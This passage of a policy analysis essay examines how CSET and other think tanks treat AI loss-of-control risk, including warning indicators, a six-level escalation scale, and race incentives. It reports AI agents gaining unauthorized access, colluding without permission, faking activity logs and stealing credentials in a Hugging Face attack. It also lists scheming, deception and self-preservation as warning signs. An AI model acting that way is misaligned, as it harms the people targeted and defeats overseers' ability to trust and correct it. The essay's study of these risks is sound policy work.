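The workshop did not settle on strong policy recommendations, so Toner and colleagues offer options. Participants were most interested in transparency.

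Companies could disclose the main indicators voluntarily or because the law requires it, either to the government or to the public. CSET suggests that they could give sensitive details to the government and a general account to everyone else. To get this information, officials could use existing voluntary partnerships with CAISI, the government's AI testing center, or compel disclosure under laws such as the Defense Production Act.

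Some participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues caution that a strict legal duty might lead companies to give their lawyers more say over what to release. A law could also lock in indicators that soon go out of date. These are real drawbacks, but METR's experience shows that a voluntary system lets the company decide what readers may see. A two-tier system would at least let the government read what Anthropic redacted. OpenAI has since said that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, which weakens the argument that a mandate would harm relations with industry.

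CSET's other transparency option is protection for whistleblowers. Most existing protections cover people who report illegal conduct, but an employee who learned that AI was running a company's research with almost no oversight might have nothing illegal to report. CSET gives the example of California's SB 53, which includes protections for employees of frontier AI companies.

The remaining options include strengthening society's defenses against cyberattacks, limiting rivals' access to computing power, and gathering intelligence on foreign AI companies. Computing power would matter more if research were highly automated, because a company with more chips could run more AI systems to do research.

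### Loss of control as "strategic surprise"

In its first finding, CSET warns of "strategic surprise", a term that security officials associate with events such as the attack on Pearl Harbor. In CSET's scenario, AI research speeds up enormously in secret, and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world. The finding doesn't mention loss of control by name.

This wording has advantages. Officials who would dismiss a machine takeover as science fiction already have agencies and procedures for avoiding surprise. They don't have to agree that a disaster is likely, because governments routinely prepare for unlikely attacks. The term also shows why secrecy inside a private company could be a public concern.

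But a government that received every indicator on CSET's list might avoid surprise and still have no way to stop a system that was escaping its developers' control. OpenAI's staff noticed unauthorized activity by agents in May 2026, but the attack on Hugging Face still took place in July. Passive loss of control might surprise nobody, since people could knowingly hand over one decision after another. The term "surprise" also draws attention to rivals, as the options on chips and foreign intelligence show, although the danger could just as easily begin in an American company.

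The policy options reflect this emphasis on knowledge. CSET suggests "break-glass" plans for sudden jumps in capability but doesn't say what they would contain or who could order a company to stop. It acknowledges that finding measures sufficient for the most extreme risks will take more work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* cites a more direct proposal for control, a "red line" under which no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. However, nobody has settled what meaningful approval would involve.

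A government that wanted to slow automated AI research would also have to limit the research itself, whichever model was doing it. In August 2026 OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The move was meant to secure that model, not to slow research. OpenAI reports that the computing power allotted to Astra-class models in the workloads it analyzed fell 59.2 percent in the following week, but researchers shifted to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline.

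## Why has CSET been more cautious about loss of control than some similar institutions?

CSET's warning of "strategic surprise" is milder than what other security think tanks now publish about loss of control, but the difference is recent. In 2024, CSET was no more cautious than CNAS, which does similar work.

### Who named the risk, and how plainly

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) to explain large-scale AI risks to national security officials. They defined a *catastrophic* event as one that demands the highest level of response a state can give and that the state at first can't manage or manages badly. An *existential* event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization. They advised officials to concentrate on catastrophes, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or a financial meltdown, because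 these were nearer and less speculative. They also warned against fixating on worst cases at the expense of developing the technology. Loss of control was one of 22 issues in their summary table.

CSET had gone slightly further by then. Its 2023 roundtable report included several capabilities that matter for loss of control, though their inclusion did not necessarily reflect CSET's own view.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit think tank, has addressed loss of control most bluntly. In February, a month after CSET published *When AI Builds AI*, IST published a whole report on the subject, *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse outcomes nobody wanted. They argue that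 even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make this a national security priority, though they don't estimate the chance.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use a method from intelligence agencies called "indications and warning". Analysts who fear an invasion list what an enemy would have to do beforehand, such as moving fuel to the border, and then watch for reports of it. For AI, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrong goal that happened to succeed in training, and gradual drift from intended behavior. They also propose a warning scale that they describe as having five levels, though it has six because it starts at zero.

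| Level | What analysts would see |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Evidence only from research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
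| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work, and large-scale harm is hard to contain |

The attack on Hugging Face is hard to rate on this scale because the scale combines where a behavior occurs with how serious it is. The attack began in a test, which suggests level 1. But the agents gained unauthorized access, worked together without permission, faked parts of their activity logs and stole real credentials, which fits much of level 4. An agency using the scale would probably need to rate location and seriousness separately.

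Other institutions also became blunter in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* (2026), and CNAS subtitled its *Sovereign Agents* "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control". IST started an initiative on recursive self-improvement. In December, Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argued that the ability to detect loss of control had fallen behind AI's other abilities. Meanwhile, the September publications on CSET's *CyberAI* page were a report on tracking AI chips, a study of where American winners of science prizes came from, and *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, in which Andrew Lohn asks what winning an AI race would be worth.

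CSET has been more cautious than these institutions since early 2026, mostly in its choice of words and subjects. Plain language isn't always more accurate, and using the term "loss of control" doesn't commit a writer to the most pessimistic view. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) uses it for the summer's events but looks for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, who mostly see an alignment crisis.

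### What Toner says in her own name

Helen Toner has spoken more plainly about loss of control than CSET has. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024), she told a Senate subcommittee that many chief executives and respected experts think people may well be unable to control AI smarter than themselves. She described two possible disasters, human extinction and a passive loss of control. She was a director at CSET at the time but stated that the views were her own.

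She didn't predict either outcome, and said she didn't know how hard such systems would be to control. Her firmest claims were that researchers had no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model was, and that at some companies the launch date determined how much safety work got done. Her time on OpenAI's board had taught her how fragile a company's internal safeguards are when money is at stake.

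By April 2026 Toner was running CSET. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) carried no such disclaimer and mentioned loss of control in only part of one sentence, in a section she labeled "An Aside". She cited AI companies' own documents as the source for the danger of systems "potentially evading human control entirely".

The hearings' different subjects may explain this change better than her new job does. The 2024 hearing was about insiders' views of AI, while the 2026 one was about Chinese theft of American technology, and she adapted her text for it from earlier testimony on trade secrets. Her requests also changed much less than her language. Both times she asked Congress to protect whistleblowers and to make companies share test results, information about their internal use of AI, and their reasons for considering their precautions adequate.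 In 2026 she added that this information overlaps very little with trade secrets, so companies could share most of it without helping Chinese rivals.

Toner's essay in The Economist and her op-ed on companies' internal models have a similar emphasis. Her views are closer to CSET's than the difference in vocabulary suggests.

### Four possible explanations

CSET describes its job as giving decision-makers "data-driven analysis" of security questions, and writing for officials can account for some of its wording, such as "strategic surprise". But IST writes for the same people, and it decided to explain loss of control to them. It had run two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and found that policymakers knew too little about the subject.

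Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the term "loss of control" in a bill in September 2025, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out, so CSET's policy audience became a weaker reason for avoiding it. The bill also shows why a careful institution might hesitate to use the term. Its definition includes a system that operates beyond its intended scope or behaves contrary to instructions, so an agent that deleted the wrong file could qualify, even if someone could stop it immediately. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly complains that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what the term means.

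The best-supported explanation is that CSET prefers documented evidence. It spent two years classifying real incidents by hand, and Arnold and Toner limited their accident brief to technology that existed or soon would. Until the summer of 2026, there was little evidence of loss of control to document. Even the Institute for Security and Technology, in the online summary of its *AI Loss of Control Risk*, concedes that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist".

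But CSET has not applied this standard evenly. It illustrated ordinary accidents with twelve invented stories and could have invented another about an agent that learned to resist being shut down. *When AI Builds AI* also relies on opinions instead of measurements.

If a lack of evidence held CSET back, it should have turned to loss of control after July 2026. Mehta (2026) published recommendations for CSIS in *Out of Bounds* on August 24, five weeks after OpenAI linked its model to the Hugging Face attack. CSET's director responded with an op-ed in her own name. But a long report can easily take more than a few months, so it is too early to say that CSET failed this test.

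There is also some evidence of disagreement among the staff. Toner said in 2025 that most of them weren't convinced that human-level AI was close. CSET's treatment of loss of control depends to some extent on who is writing, as one would expect if the staff disagree. Toner is an author of the accident brief, the roundtable report and *When AI Builds AI*, which all raise the subject in some form. Other people wrote CSET's incident taxonomy and its proposed reporting form, neither of which has a field for it. But Toner also co-wrote the specification brief, which leaves out a machine's tendency to protect itself. The pattern could also reflect a division of labor, with Toner taking the subjects she knows best.

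Political caution is the explanation with the least support. According to Lawfare, the idea of a race against China is at the center of the Trump administration's deregulation of AI, and a think tank that needs access to officials might not want to seem opposed to it. The motive is plausible, but that doesn't mean CSET acted on it, and CSET said little about loss of control in 2021, long before the administration's policy existed. In 2026 Toner also told a Republican-led committee that the government could use the Defense Production Act to make AI companies share information. An institution that mainly wanted to please the White House would probably have left that out. Her support for a whistleblower bill is weaker evidence of independence, because it was the chairman's own bill.

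### Did funders worried about extinction steer CSET?

Some critics have the opposite concern, that people worried about distant catastrophes have too much influence in Washington. Politico reported this criticism in October 2023. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), the article revealed that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation with then Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had such a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Critics feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

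Lazzaro doesn't mention CSET, but critics could make the same argument about it, because the same foundation funded its launch. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* mentions CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, and repeats a description of him as a "luminary in the effective altruist community". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about extinction from AI. The article also quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, who thinks it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He is objecting to a conflict of interest, so his objection would apply even if the fellows gave excellent advice.

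CSET's publications don't fit the charge. If it were true of CSET, the center should have written a great deal about extinction and loss of control, especially in its early years, when it depended on the foundation's launch grant, and neglected the harms that AI is causing now. But the 2021 accident brief contained one sentence on resistance to control, and CSET dealt with the subject most directly in 2026, after a year in which its largest donors were Google.org and Craig Falls. It also studied false accusations of fraud and wrongful cuts to home care, and proposed mandatory incident reports that could cover any kind of AI system.

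Funding doesn't explain the contrast with CNAS either. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has also funded work there, as CNAS acknowledges in a report from its technology program.

A weaker version of the charge is harder to dismiss. A funder can shape an institution by choosing what it will study and who will lead it, without asking for a particular conclusion. Open Philanthropy raised the danger of accidents in its grant notice, and CSET has published a lot about them. But Matheny and Toner may have wanted to study accidents anyway, and the publications can't show what CSET would have studied with a different funder.

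### Does a security frame feed a race?

Other critics think that security institutions make loss of control more likely by encouraging countries to race. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compare the alarm in Washington over DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, with the reaction to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. They argue that preoccupation with who is winning keeps people from asking basic questions. Khlaaf and Myers West raised a similar concern about military AI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), security scholars debate whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AI reaches human level.

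*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) explains how a race could cause harm. It draws on a 2018 study that Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn wrote before Lohn joined CSET. They argued that military AI is riskiest just after it makes something new possible. During this "break-in period", errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to use the technology before the period ends.

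The incentive can be strong even when both sides know the danger. Suppose two countries are each about to finish a very capable model. Each has a 1 percent chance of losing control of its model if it tests for a year, and a 5 percent chance if it tests for only three months. Both governments rate the harm of losing control at 100 and the harm of coming second at 10. If each expects the other to hurry, the shorter test adds 4 to its expected harm from losing control (4 percent of 100) but avoids the harm of 10 from coming second. Both therefore hurry, neither gets ahead, and the chance that at least one loses control rises from about 2 percent to nearly 10 percent.

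In a September 2026 report for CSET, Lohn argues that winning an AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit. A better model first has to give its owner a specific advantage over a rival. The owner then needs what Lohn calls a "theory of victory", a plan for turning that advantage into a benefit such as profit or success in a war while the rival tries to prevent it. Lohn considers eight types of advantage and concludes that AI will be decisive in only a limited number of cases, because of bottlenecks, countermeasures and leads that may be small and brief. In some cases, AI could be counterproductive.

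Lohn groups theories of victory into six categories. The United States has mainly relied on dominance, which means imposing its will on a weaker competitor. It has also used denial, which means keeping rivals from reaching their goals, for example through export controls. Another category is cooperation, which spreads supply chains and rewards among partners.

This argument could change the outcome of the example. Suppose a lead gives a country a real advantage half the time, and the advantage leads to a worthwhile result half the time. The expected loss from coming second then falls from 10 to 2.5. That is less than the loss of 4 from a shorter test, so both governments do better to test for the full year.

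Lohn's case is weakest if AI can speed up AI research, because a small lead might then grow instead of disappearing. People who want the United States to be the first to build superintelligence expect such a lead to be decisive. *When AI Builds AI* treats such acceleration as possible. The two CSET publications, both from the same year, therefore give officials different ways to think about a lead, and CSET would help them by working out when each applies.

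If CSET contributes to a race, we would expect its publications to treat rivals as the main danger and speed as the main remedy. Some of them lean that way. *Outpaced* (August 2026) treats the government's approval process for software as a major barrier to getting secure systems to the armed forces quickly. The September report on tracking chips is about enforcing export controls. In its press release on Toner's 2026 testimony, CSET said her recommendations would counter threats "while maintaining U.S. advantage".

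Other publications lean the opposite way. Imbrie and Kania warned in 2019 about rushing untested systems into service, and Lohn's report gives officials a reason to care less about winning. Toner testified to senators in 2024 that fear of losing to China was a much weaker argument against regulation than it seemed. She thought China was far from overtaking the United States and that well-designed rules need not slow American companies. In 2026 she warned that worries about stolen technology must not become an excuse to keep governments and the public uninformed about risks.

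The record therefore fits this charge better than the one about funders, but only in part. It doesn't show that CSET's work has made anyone move faster. Approving military software more quickly doesn't shorten the testing of a frontier model. Export controls could even allow more testing, because a country with a longer lead has more time to test. But they wouldn't reduce competition among American companies, which was the pressure Toner described to senators in 2024.
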